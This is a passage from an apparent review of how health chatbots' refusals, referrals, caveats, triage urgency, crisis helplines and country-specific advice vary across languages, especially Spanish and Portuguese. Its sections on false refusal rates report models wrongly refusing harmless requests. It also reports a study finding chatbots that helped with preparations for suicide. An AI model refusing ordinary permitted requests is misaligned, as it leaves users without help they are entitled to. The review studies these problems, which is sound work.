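With zero refusals in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, so there could be a small difference between English and Spanish, though it would affect few people. However, an answer counted as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. A reply with one vague sentence about swelling and a suggestion to ask a doctor would not count, although it would be nearly as useless to the reader.

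### Refusals outside medicine

Refusal rates vary more between languages when the request sounds dangerous. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer hateful. Rates were substantially higher in Spanish and consistently low in Chinese. The researchers suspect that informal language and idioms caused the refusals. Sentence length did not, since the refused sentences were about as long as the others. Spanish health questions might trigger refusals in the same way, because people often use slang for sex, drugs and parts of the body, but this is speculative. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are also now quite old.

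For Portuguese, the best figures come from *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how 22 models respond to requests that would shift power between people or groups. The refusal rate in Portuguese did not differ significantly from the average across the eight languages tested, for any of the four types of request. Individual models varied, however. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 12.5% of requests in Portuguese, its lowest rate, and 22.7% in Hindi, its highest. That gap is three times what chance would produce. A low rate is not necessarily good, since refusing such a request may be the right response.

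Context can matter more than language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports how often small models refused harmless prompts that sound harmful. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% of the prompts about violence in French and 13% in German. When the researchers added a prefix that set the request in a supreme court, the rates rose to 40% in French and 54% in German. A professional setting can therefore widen a small difference between languages. A hospital that adds its own instructions to a chatbot would need to test them in every language its patients use.

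An older model, Llama 2, refused harmless requests more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025). The researchers think that models are more cautious in languages in which they have had little safety training. If so, models should refuse fewer harmless requests in Spanish and Portuguese than in most other languages, because developers have more text in those two to train on.

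In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics in the company's own tests. A low overall rate could still hide a high refusal rate in one language, unless that language made up much of the test. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared responses to harmful requests in seven languages, which did not include Spanish or Portuguese, and found minimal differences.

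### Advice to see a professional in other languages

The clearest count of referrals and disclaimers in two languages comes from English and Chinese. Wang, Chen and Sheng (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B*, found that GPT-3.5 advised consulting a doctor or other provider in 65.6% of English answers (118 of 180) and 57.4% of Chinese ones (109 of 190). On questions about clinical practice, it said that it was not a doctor, or could not diagnose or treat, in 10.0% of English answers and 11.6% of Chinese ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the two languages are equal. The true gap in referrals could be anywhere from about zero to 18 percentage points in favour of English.

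Italian is much closer to Spanish and Portuguese. Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, wrote 57 questions of the kind that relatives of patients with severe brain injuries ask. They asked GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, each question once in English and once in Italian. Both models often recommended consulting a professional. The only significant difference was that o1 did so more often than GPT-4o in Italian (p = 0.04), which does not show that referrals differed between Italian and English.

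Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) measured harm directly in English and Arabic answers. For *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot 23 questions about adjusting diabetes medicines during the Ramadan fast, twice in each language, two weeks apart. The advice was harmful or contradicted the international guideline in 19 of 138 Arabic answers (13.8%) and 11 of 138 English ones (8.0%). About 77% of answers in each language followed the guideline fully, so Arabic had more wrong answers and fewer partly correct ones. Language had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.79) or on a separate safety score (p = 0.064).

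That safety score, from 0 to 3, took account of warnings and advice to consult a clinician as well as harmful instructions. Gemini's Arabic answers averaged 2.98, so only one of the 46 lost a point. Yet eight of those answers were harmful or contradicted the guideline, so at least seven of the eight got full marks for safety. Some may have departed from the guideline in harmless ways, or the scorer may have considered a wrong dose safe enough if "check with your doctor" followed it. It's impossible to tell from the score, because it combines caution with correctness.

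A mistake in training can also make referrals disappear from some languages. In *HerHealthEval*, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label questions about women's health as "routine" or "see a doctor". They generated the training labels by searching the source answers for English keywords, and ran the same search on the French and Arabic translations. The translations didn't contain the English terms for consulting a doctor, so the search labelled most of the translated questions "routine".

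The trained model then classified as routine 99.4% of the French and Arabic questions that needed a doctor, compared with 71.1% of the English ones. When the researchers instead copied the labels from the English originals, the rates fell to 57.2% in French and 55.8% in Arabic. Those rates are still far too high, and the model had missed 71.8% in English even before training. The faulty version nevertheless looked good on consistency, because a model that calls nearly everything routine rarely gives conflicting answers. Training also nearly eliminated another kind of caution. The model had recognised 85.6% of the English questions that lacked important details and needed a follow-up question, but after training it recognised almost none.

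### Which caveats an answer includes

Two answers can both recommend a doctor and still warn about different things. Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, compared answers part by part. They put 426 questions about diseases to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. One question was whether stopping denosumab, a drug for osteoporosis, raises the risk of spinal fractures. GPT-4o split each answer into five parts, then compared each part with the same part of the English answer. Across the three languages and four models, these shares of each part were inconsistent with English:

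| Part of the answer | Inconsistent with English |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the question | 15–38% |
| Benefits and outcomes | 31–63% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 38–78% |
| Caveats about individual circumstances | 60–86% |
| Advice to consult professionals or follow public health guidance | 43–83% |

The direct answer varied least between languages, and the caveats varied most. Someone who asks about denosumab in two languages will usually get the same basic answer, but often with different exceptions. One sentence in the article lists caveats and professional advice among the consistent parts, which is probably a mistake because the article's figures show the opposite.

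The percentages overstate how much the caution itself changes. Answers count as "inconsistent" if they contradict each other, overlap only partly, or if one lacks a part the other has. If the English answer mentions kidney disease and pregnancy as reasons for care, and the German one mentions only kidney disease, that can count as inconsistent. Two differently worded English questions might also produce different caveats, but Schlicht and colleagues didn't test this. The figures also don't show which language was more cautious. The best clue is that Turkish answers often left out guidelines, caveats and professional advice altogether, while German answers, like English ones, tended to be long.

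GPT-4o made the comparisons. It often disagreed with human readers about whether to label a difference partial overlap, contradiction or irrelevance, so the researchers merged the three into one category. After the merge, its agreement with the readers was moderate in German and substantial in Turkish and Chinese. The study therefore gives good evidence that caveats change more than conclusions, but weak evidence about how often a change would mislead a patient.

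### How firmly models state their answers

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) carefully compared hedging in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, but not Spanish or Portuguese. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, not specifically health. Models seldom state their confidence unprompted, so the researchers included ten sample answers in each prompt, half expressing certainty and half expressing doubt. Native speakers, or classifiers trained on their ratings, then labelled each expression as weak, moderate or strong.

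GPT-4o's expressions of confidence differed sharply between languages and broadly matched those of human speakers. In Japanese, 59% were weak, such as "I think", while 96% in English and 91% in French were moderate or strong. Strong expressions alone made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

When GPT-4o used a strong expression of certainty such as "definitely", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Some of that gap arises because it answered fewer questions correctly in Mandarin overall, 75.8% against 81.0% in English. But the gap among its most confident answers was 7 points, a little more than the overall gap of 5, so a Mandarin speaker had slightly more reason to distrust "definitely" than the difference in overall accuracy would suggest.

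A hedge helps only if readers heed it. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the opening words of answers to hard geography questions, in English and in their other language, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English translation. Japanese answers contained more hedges, but because readers discounted them, the risk of relying on a wrong answer was about as high as in English. People relied most on answers that expressed neither confidence nor doubt, which is how models usually answer.

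These results show that counting hedges is a poor way to measure caution. If a chatbot used "puede que" in Spanish as often as "may" in English, Spanish speakers might still read more or less doubt into it. GPT-4o used weak expressions about as rarely in French, the closest language in the study to Spanish and Portuguese, as in English. That is a reason to expect Spanish and Portuguese to differ little from English, but the study didn't test either language.

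### MIRA and what answers leave out

If an answer contains no refusal and no disclaimer in either language, it may still be less useful in one of them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, built a test to detect this in English and Chinese. They wrote 60 low-risk questions on subjects such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine and the follow-up of thyroid nodules. Each question exists in 72 versions, which makes 4,320 prompts. The versions combine:

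- English or Chinese
- formal or colloquial style
- wording that signals high or low health literacy, meaning a person's ability to understand and use health information
- a direct question, a polite opening or a short introduction
- no added framing, a reference to an authority such as a medical association, or an admission such as "I know you are not a doctor, but..."

Style and health literacy vary separately, so a formal question can be vague and contain no medical terms, while a colloquial one can use them correctly.

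Five models answered all the prompts: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4-mini then scored every answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on deflection (avoiding the question), defensive disclaimers and missing information. Missing information includes omitted explanations, time frames, signs of danger and next steps, which are much of what a patient needs to decide whether to see a doctor.

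Deflection and disclaimers were almost absent everywhere, with no model averaging above 1.002 on either scale. This fits the low disclaimer rate in English, but the questions were general and low-risk, so they gave little cause for either. The scoring of disclaimers is also largely unproven. Human checkers agreed perfectly with the grader, GPT-5.4-mini, on 230 answers, but nearly all of those answers scored 1, so the check could not show whether the grader would recognise a disclaimer-heavy answer.

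Missing information was where the answers differed. The averages ranged from 2.16 for DeepSeek to 2.95 for Llama. To compare groups of users, Xu and colleagues calculate a Differential Treatment Index, which is one group's average score for missing information minus another's. A positive result means that the first group's answers left out more. They use three versions, all with the same reference group:

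| Index | Average score for | Minus average score for |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Chinese, colloquial, low literacy | English, formal, high literacy |
| Language | Chinese, formal, high literacy | English, formal, high literacy |
| Health literacy | English, formal, low literacy | English, formal, high literacy |

The core index compares prompts that differ in three ways, so it can show a gap but not its cause. The other two indexes each compare prompts that differ in only one way. For example, if a model scored 2.0 for the reference group and 2.3 for the same questions in formal, high-literacy Chinese, its language index would be +0.3, and language would be the only difference between the prompts.

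The language index was negative for four of the five models, between −0.08 and −0.34, so their Chinese answers left out less than their English ones. Only Llama's Chinese answers left out more (+0.11). DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese companies, but GPT-5.4 and Claude also did better in Chinese, so the developer's home language cannot fully explain the difference. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored the answers, may have been more lenient with the Chinese ones. Still, the results contradict the assumption that answers in every language other than English leave out more.

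The health literacy index was positive for all five models, between +0.08 and +0.15, and the equivalent comparison within Chinese gave +0.09 to +0.19. Missing information depended on whether the question used medical terms and gave clear details. Colloquial style made no difference once the researchers accounted for health literacy. The people most affected are therefore the least able to notice that something is missing. The effect is small on a five-point scale, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether it changes what patients understand or do. Still, it appeared in both languages and in every model, so it is more likely than the language effect to carry over to Spanish and Portuguese.

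Two medically trained researchers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors, so none of this was due to false statements. Answers that are correct but incomplete could also explain the conflicting accuracy results in Spanish.

Results also differed widely between two models adapted to medicine. Med42, a small model based on Llama 3, had severe information loss in 45.3% of its Chinese answers and 24.0% of its English ones. HuatuoGPT, a larger model, had it in 6.9% and 8.9%. Xu and colleagues also tried the five general models on 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The models that left out more in the test generally left out more on these posts too, though the comparison uses only ten averages, one for each model in each language.

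Adding a sentence to the question did not get users fuller answers. In English, citing an authority raised the score for missing information by 0.12, and acknowledging that the chatbot is not a doctor raised it by 0.06. In Chinese, neither addition made answers significantly worse. A cautious English speaker who acknowledges the chatbot's limits might therefore receive slightly less information than one who just asks the question.

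Developer-side instructions worked better, but not for every model. Xu and colleagues told the models to give everyone the same medical content, adapt only the wording, include signs of danger and reasons to seek care, and avoid stock disclaimers and referrals without an explanation. The score for missing information improved by 0.18 for Claude and 0.13 for Qwen, and slightly for GPT-5.4 and Llama. It worsened by 0.05 for DeepSeek, which had left out the least to begin with.

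## Does the language change how urgently a chatbot sends someone to care?

Language changed how urgently one model advised one patient in a 2026 experiment. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the patient's headache nearly the same severity score in six languages but recommended the emergency room at very different rates. Spanish produced more urgent advice than English when a sentence placed the patient in the United States. Without that sentence, the difference between the two languages could have been chance. The experiment did not include Portuguese. Larger tests in English show that chatbots' advice can be too urgent or not urgent enough, and that the error rate depends heavily on the type of case and the form of the answer.

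### One headache in six languages

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) uses the case of a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache that painkillers did not relieve, worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots in front of the eyes. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from raised pressure inside the skull, which is far more urgent. Wong chose an ambiguous case because small influences can change whether a model recommends an appointment or the emergency room when the choice is close. This makes the test sensitive, but it probably also makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical patient.

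Wong wrote the message separately in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic instead of using machine translation, and sent each version to the model 30 times. Wong instructed the model in English to give a severity score from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then ran all six versions again with a location anchor, a sentence in the language of the message that asked the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

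| | Average severity, no country named | Emergency room, no country named | Emergency room, US named | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% | +10.0 |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% | +56.7 |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% | +60.0 |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% | +76.7 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0.0% | 73.3% | +73.3 |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0.0% | 46.7% | +46.7 |

When no country was named, the model recommended the emergency room in 9 of 30 English runs and 4 of 30 Spanish runs. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five, so these runs don't show that Spanish speakers get less urgent advice. The model never recommended the emergency room in the Hindi or Japanese runs, which is much harder to explain by chance.

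Naming the United States had a much larger effect in Spanish, where the rate rose from 13.3% to 70.0%, than in English, where it rose from 30.0% to 40.0%. The Spanish increase was 46.7 percentage points larger. With only 30 runs in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 78 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The 10-point rise in English could be due to chance.

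### Does the model guess the country from the language?

Wong's explanation is that the model infers a country from the language and follows that country's medical habits. A message in Japanese would suggest Japan, where people usually go to a clinic first, while one in English would suggest the United States, where doctors send patients to the emergency room more readily.

The results for English-speaking patients placed in other countries fit this explanation. The emergency-room rate fell from 30% to 6.7% when Wong placed the patient in Tokyo, and to zero in Mumbai. The drop for Mumbai is well beyond chance, but the drop for Tokyo is borderline. Adding the United States to the English message changed the rate only slightly, which also fits, since the model may already have been answering as if the patient were there.

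Wong also had the model translate the Japanese message into English and then triage the translation. It recommended the emergency room in 36.7% of runs, compared with 30% for the original English message and zero for the Japanese. The Japanese message therefore did not describe milder symptoms, and the model could evidently understand it. The result is consistent with the model guessing the writer's country, but also with it having learned to recommend appointments to people who write in Japanese, wherever they live. There was no translation check for Spanish.

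The main problem for Wong's explanation is that the rates still differed widely when every message named the same country. If language mattered only as a clue to location, the six rates should have been similar. Instead they ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, with Spanish 30 points above English. Chance alone would produce a gap of 30 points or more about one time in 25, so the Spanish gap is not strong evidence by itself, but Arabic and Chinese exceeded English by 50 points or more. Country clearly affects the advice, and language seems to have a further effect that Wong's account leaves out.

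The added sentence may mean something different in each language. A US location is unremarkable in an English message, but in a Spanish one it could suggest an immigrant or a visitor with no regular doctor, for whom the emergency room may be the easiest way to get care. Or any extra sentence about location may make the model more cautious in some languages. Both explanations are guesses. Testing them would take a Spanish message set in Madrid or Mexico City, and another with an added sentence unrelated to location. The model's written reasoning doesn't help, because it never mentioned geography in any language.

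Wong recommends that developers state the patient's country in the model's instructions or have the chatbot ask for it. Either would help a Hindi speaker in San Francisco whom the model might otherwise treat as a patient in India. But neither would make the chatbot's advice consistent across languages. In Wong's results, naming the country replaced a 17-point gap in favour of English with a 30-point gap in favour of Spanish.

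The experiment also used only one case, one model and one wording per language, and neither clinicians nor independent native speakers checked that the messages matched. All the instructions were in English, which may have affected the results in the other languages. No clinician judged what care the patient needed. If the right answer was the emergency room, the model under-triaged 70% of the English runs and 87% of the Spanish ones when no country was named. If a prompt appointment would have been enough, it over-triaged 70% of the Spanish runs that named the United States.

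The category "doctor's appointment" is also broad. It could mean seeing a doctor the same afternoon or, for many patients in Spain's public system, waiting ten days.

On another set of cases that had a reference standard, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended too little urgency and too much at similar rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 of its answers to respiratory questions, of which 9.3% recommended less urgent care than the standard and 6.7% recommended more urgent care. Of the 50 answers to high-risk questions, 8 recommended less urgent care than the standard. More emergency-room advice in one language could therefore correct some errors and create others.

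### What triage errors look like in English

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) provides one English baseline, though its best-known figure is based on very few cases. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 versions in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, whether relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The chatbot had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now).

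The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies is based on 64 responses about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of those responses, 28 of them about asthma. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but to miss some that become dangerous as they develop.

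The chatbot recommended more urgent care than needed in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, usually a scheduled doctor's visit and never the emergency department. It did this 95.3% of the time when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% of the time when it also had objective findings, such as test results. Most people asking a chatbot from home can report only their symptoms.

The answer format also changes the error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 original cases, without the variations, through six other models. With the original instructions, which required a letter as the answer and banned clarifying questions, 16.7% of responses to the four emergency cases under-triaged the patient. The rate rose to 50% when the team rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and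 let the models answer freely. It was 20.8% when the models received the same rewritten messages but had to answer with a letter.

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. The answers about ketoacidosis typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. This is sensible advice for someone without test results, but it is hard to assign to a single lettered category. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the models' answers judged 20 safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

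Forced choice can also make a model look worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the original test's 51.6% is a poor estimate of how many real emergencies a chatbot would miss. They don't overturn that test, because the team did not test ChatGPT Health.

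This matters for Wong's experiment too, because Gemini had to reduce its advice to one of three actions. Advice such as "See a doctor today, and go to the emergency room if your vision gets worse" could count as either an appointment or an emergency. If Gemini classified such advice differently in Spanish and English, the recorded rates would differ even if its advice in ordinary conversation were the same.

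Psychiatric cases produced almost the opposite pattern of errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 cases ranging from routine care to emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses (5.5%), but because the same chatbots and similar cases recur in the data, the true rate could be from 1.8% to 15.9%. Across all levels of urgency, the chatbots recommended care sooner than necessary in 763 of their 786 errors.

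| Urgency of the case | ChatGPT Health, mostly physical illness: correct | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent or routine | 35.2% | 46.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks (psychiatric: within one week) | 93.0% | 19.6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Emergency | 48.4% | 94.4% |

The columns differ in models and cases as well as in whether the illness is physical or mental. Response format probably doesn't explain the contrast, because Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same lean towards urgency when the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter. Some of the errors on intermediate cases may reflect ambiguity in the cases, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time.

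The 15 chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order. They differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Wong's results look similar, with nearly equal severity scores but different recommended actions. Language may therefore change the threshold at which a model recommends the emergency room without changing how severe it rates the symptoms. If so, gaps between languages should be largest in borderline cases and small for an obvious stroke.

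### Triage in Spanish and Portuguese

A chatbot also has to understand how patients describe their symptoms. For *The impact of colloquial Spanish on AI-mediated triage in the emergency department*, Kennedy and Chavez-Petit wrote a conversation between an English-speaking nurse and a Spanish-speaking woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal internal bleeding. They wrote the patient's 14 answers in both standard and colloquial Spanish, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1, Google Translate and DeepL translate both versions.

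The four systems averaged 3.75 errors in the standard version and 15.75 in the colloquial one. Some errors changed the clinical meaning. DeepL translated "ando marcando", the patient's phrase for spotting blood, as "I've been dialing", so a nurse reading the translation would miss one of the main signs of the emergency.

This was a test of translation, and none of the systems decided how soon the woman needed care. The colloquial version mixed expressions from the Caribbean, Mexico, Central America and South America, so no real patient would speak quite this way. The scorers also knew which version they were grading. A chatbot that answers directly in Spanish might understand "marcando" even if a translation program does not. Still, triage tests in standard Spanish could miss errors caused by a patient's own wording. Wong's experiment used only one Spanish wording, so it can't show how much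 the wording matters.

Faccio and Feitosa tested whether small open models could apply the Manchester Triage System in Portuguese (*Assessment of Small-Scale Large Language Models for Portuguese-Language Patient Triage*). Hospitals use this system to sort patients into five colours, from red for life-threatening conditions to blue for non-urgent ones, each with a maximum waiting time. Four models each classified 39 invented patients three times under each of three sets of instructions, producing 1,404 responses.

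Only 32.9% of the responses matched the answer key, compared with about 20% expected from picking colours at random. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, reached 45.3%. On average, 88.5% of a model's errors overstated the urgency. Gemma3:12b never under-triaged a patient when the researchers counted its most common answer to each set of instructions, but it gave the right colour only about 28% of the time. The shortest instructions produced the most accurate answers, but also the largest share of under-triage among the errors.

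These results are a weak guide to what a leading chatbot would tell a Brazilian. The models were small enough to run on a local computer, and they received vital signs and instructions written for clinical use. GPT-5 wrote the patient cases and assigned the correct triage colours, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements with GPT-5. There was no English version for comparison, and the models may over-triage just as much in English, as the psychiatric results suggest larger models do.

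The closest comparison between Portuguese and English concerns long-term heart risk. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* reports how well models assigned patients to European risk categories from case descriptions in both languages. GPT-4o's agreement with the reference categories, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 in Portuguese and 0.68 in English, and GPT-5's was 0.68 and 0.69. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.22 higher in English and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.16 higher in Portuguese, but neither difference was statistically significant. Triage also involves recommending an action, and in Wong's experiment the model recommended different actions across languages even though it rated the danger almost equally in all of them.

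### Replies to suicidal messages

When someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide, a useful reply usually includes a helpline number that works where they are. Someone in Madrid, for example, needs Spain's 024 line rather than the US line, 988. The available tests cover parts of this problem, but none compares replies to the same suicidal message in English and in Spanish or Portuguese.

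Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question for Spanish in *Sources of Truth*. In June and July 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions in seven languages, including "What crisis resources are there for suicidal thoughts?" The Spanish answers cited almost as many sources as the English ones, an average of 11.2 compared with 12.3. But only 11.3% of the Spanish citations led to websites on the national domains of Spanish-speaking countries. The Spanish answers most often cited Spanish-language pages on US government sites, such as MedlinePlus.

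Those pages may have been right for the testers, who were all in the United States and whose location was visible from their internet connections. Someone asking from Bogotá might get different links. The percentages also combine all three questions, and Nguyen and colleagues recorded the links in each answer instead of how urgently it told the person to seek help.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) scores whether a chatbot offers local help. One language model plays a distressed person, and another scores the whole conversation. Under the scoring rules, a chatbot should refer users in Mexico to Mexican services such as Línea de la Vida and SAPTEL, and US users to 988. Chacón Sartori built scenarios in Mexican Spanish and US English but reports results only for the Spanish ones.

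Across five runs of the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 2 to 10 out of 10 for providing crisis resources, although its scores were the steadiest overall of the three models tested. The simulated user improvised, so the conversations were not identical. With that much variation, a researcher who ran one conversation in each language could easily find a large gap between languages by chance.

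Spanish speakers are not the only users who get phone numbers for the wrong country. Scienceline describes a study of 29 chatbots in which 23 suggested emergency care, and 18 of those first gave a number for a different country. Most of the chatbots gave US numbers, according to *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, an account by Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, where the research took place. They seem to have defaulted to the United States when they didn't know where the user was.

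OpenAI says it chooses which helplines ChatGPT shows based on the user's location, through a partner called ThroughLine. If this works as described, a Spanish speaker in Houston should see US services and one in Madrid should see services in Spain, whatever language they write in.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to 988, the US crisis line, using 14 English descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of them. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. If an irrelevant detail can stop the banner from appearing in English, a change of language might too, but the study did not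 test other languages.

A chatbot has to recognise the danger before it can respond with the right urgency. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) evaluates how well models detect suicidal thoughts in texts in six languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. A model that detects them may still reply badly. *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may urge someone to seek support while also helping with practical preparations for death. Such a reply would be counted as safe if researchers compared languages only by counting helpline numbers.

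## Do answers fit the country the user lives in?

Chatbots can give advice that suits another country better than the user's own. In a 2026 test on Brazil's official treatment guidelines, the best general-purpose model misjudged about one true-or-false statement in five. In a smaller study of colorectal cancer screening, ChatGPT's advice fully matched local practice in 41% to 63% of cases, depending on the country. Neither study covered Portugal, Spain or Mexico.

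### What differs between countries

National bodies turn the same medical research into different rules. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Under US guidelines, doctors estimate a patient's fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about 10 variables. In German-speaking countries, doctors use a tool that combines bone density, age and sex with about 50 other variables. The same patient could qualify for treatment under one system but not the other.

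Screening for colorectal cancer varies more visibly between countries. Recent US guidelines lowered the starting age from 50 to 45, whereas those in Argentina and Brazil recommend a stool test every two years from age 50 to 75, according to the review *Advances in colorectal cancer screening and detection*. Japan starts at 40. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* reports differences in starting age and type of test even among the G7 countries, and suggests that they reflect each country's population, culture and testing capacity. A chatbot that tells a healthy 47-year-old in São Paulo to book a screening test is following US guidelines rather than Brazil's.

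Other differences come from law, trade and geography. A medicine that requires a prescription in one country may be sold without one in another, under a different brand name. People also get medical care in different ways and call different emergency numbers. The diseases they are likely to catch differ too, which can change the right answer to an ordinary question.

### A fever in five countries

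An adult who has had a fever and aching muscles for two days might ask a chatbot, "Estou com febre e dores no corpo. Posso tomar ibuprofeno?" ("I have a fever and body aches. Can I take ibuprofen?"). In Porto, Portugal, ibuprofen would be a reasonable choice for most adults who haven't travelled recently. In Recife, Brazil, the fever could be dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, so the person should avoid ibuprofen and aspirin until a doctor has ruled it out, because both drugs can make bleeding worse. Paracetamol is the usual alternative. For Spanish speakers, the right answer differs in the same way between Madrid and Veracruz, on Mexico's Gulf coast.

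| | Dengue without travel | Dipyrone (metamizole) | Emergency number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Common in much of the country | No prescription needed | 192 (ambulance) |
| Mexico | Common in many regions | Widely used | 911 |
| Portugal | Very unlikely on the mainland | Prescription only | 112 |
| Spain | Very unlikely | Prescription only | 112 |
| United States | Unlikely in most states, common in Puerto Rico | Not approved | 911 |

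The right answer also depends on whether dipyrone, a drug for pain and fever, is available where the user lives. Brazilians take it as routinely as paracetamol, and doctors there commonly recommend either for dengue. The United States withdrew it in the 1970s because it can, rarely, cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A chatbot that follows US practice might alarm a user in Brazil about a common medicine, while one that follows Brazilian practice might recommend a drug that a Brazilian in Boston can't buy. Even "take paracetamol" needs adapting for the United States, where the drug is called acetaminophen. Someone who doesn't know they are the same drug could take both and double the dose.

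Advice on when to see a doctor also has to fit the country. For an ordinary fever, a chatbot might reasonably say to see a doctor if the temperature hasn't come down in three days. With dengue, the most dangerous phase often begins as the fever falls, and the signs to watch for are severe stomach pain, repeated vomiting and bleeding from the nose or gums. A dengue patient who followed the ordinary advice might stay at home because their temperature was falling.

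A chatbot could say that anyone who lives in or has just visited an area with dengue should take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. It would then not need to guess the user's country or ask for it, and the advice would also protect someone in Porto who flew back from Recife last week. A chatbot that relied only on the phone's current location would miss that person.

### Colorectal cancer advice in four countries

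In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT adapts to national guidelines. They wrote 54 cases with patients of different ages and family histories. The cases asked questions a surgeon might ask, such as who needs screening and how soon to repeat a colonoscopy after removing a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. In April 2025, researchers in Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom each put all 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 in English. They compared the answers with guidelines for each country. Italy and Romania had no national guidelines for some cases, so two colorectal surgeons from each of those countries judged the answers against local practice.

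| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 27 (50.0%) | 23 (42.6%) | 4 (7.4%) |
| Italy | 34 (63.0%) | 15 (27.8%) | 5 (9.3%) |
| Romania | 22 (40.7%) | 32 (59.3%) | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 30 (55.6%) | 17 (31.5%) | 7 (13.0%) |

Romania had the fewest correct answers but no incorrect ones. All of the last 24 cases there scored "partly correct", probably because the country has no detailed guidelines on polyps and follow-up for an answer to match. The British errors are harder to excuse because the United Kingdom has strong national guidelines, and ChatGPT misinterpreted how often they recommend follow-up. In one case, it recommended yearly tests for a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed, although the guidelines set an interval of three years. Some answers also had confident headings that didn't match the advice underneath.

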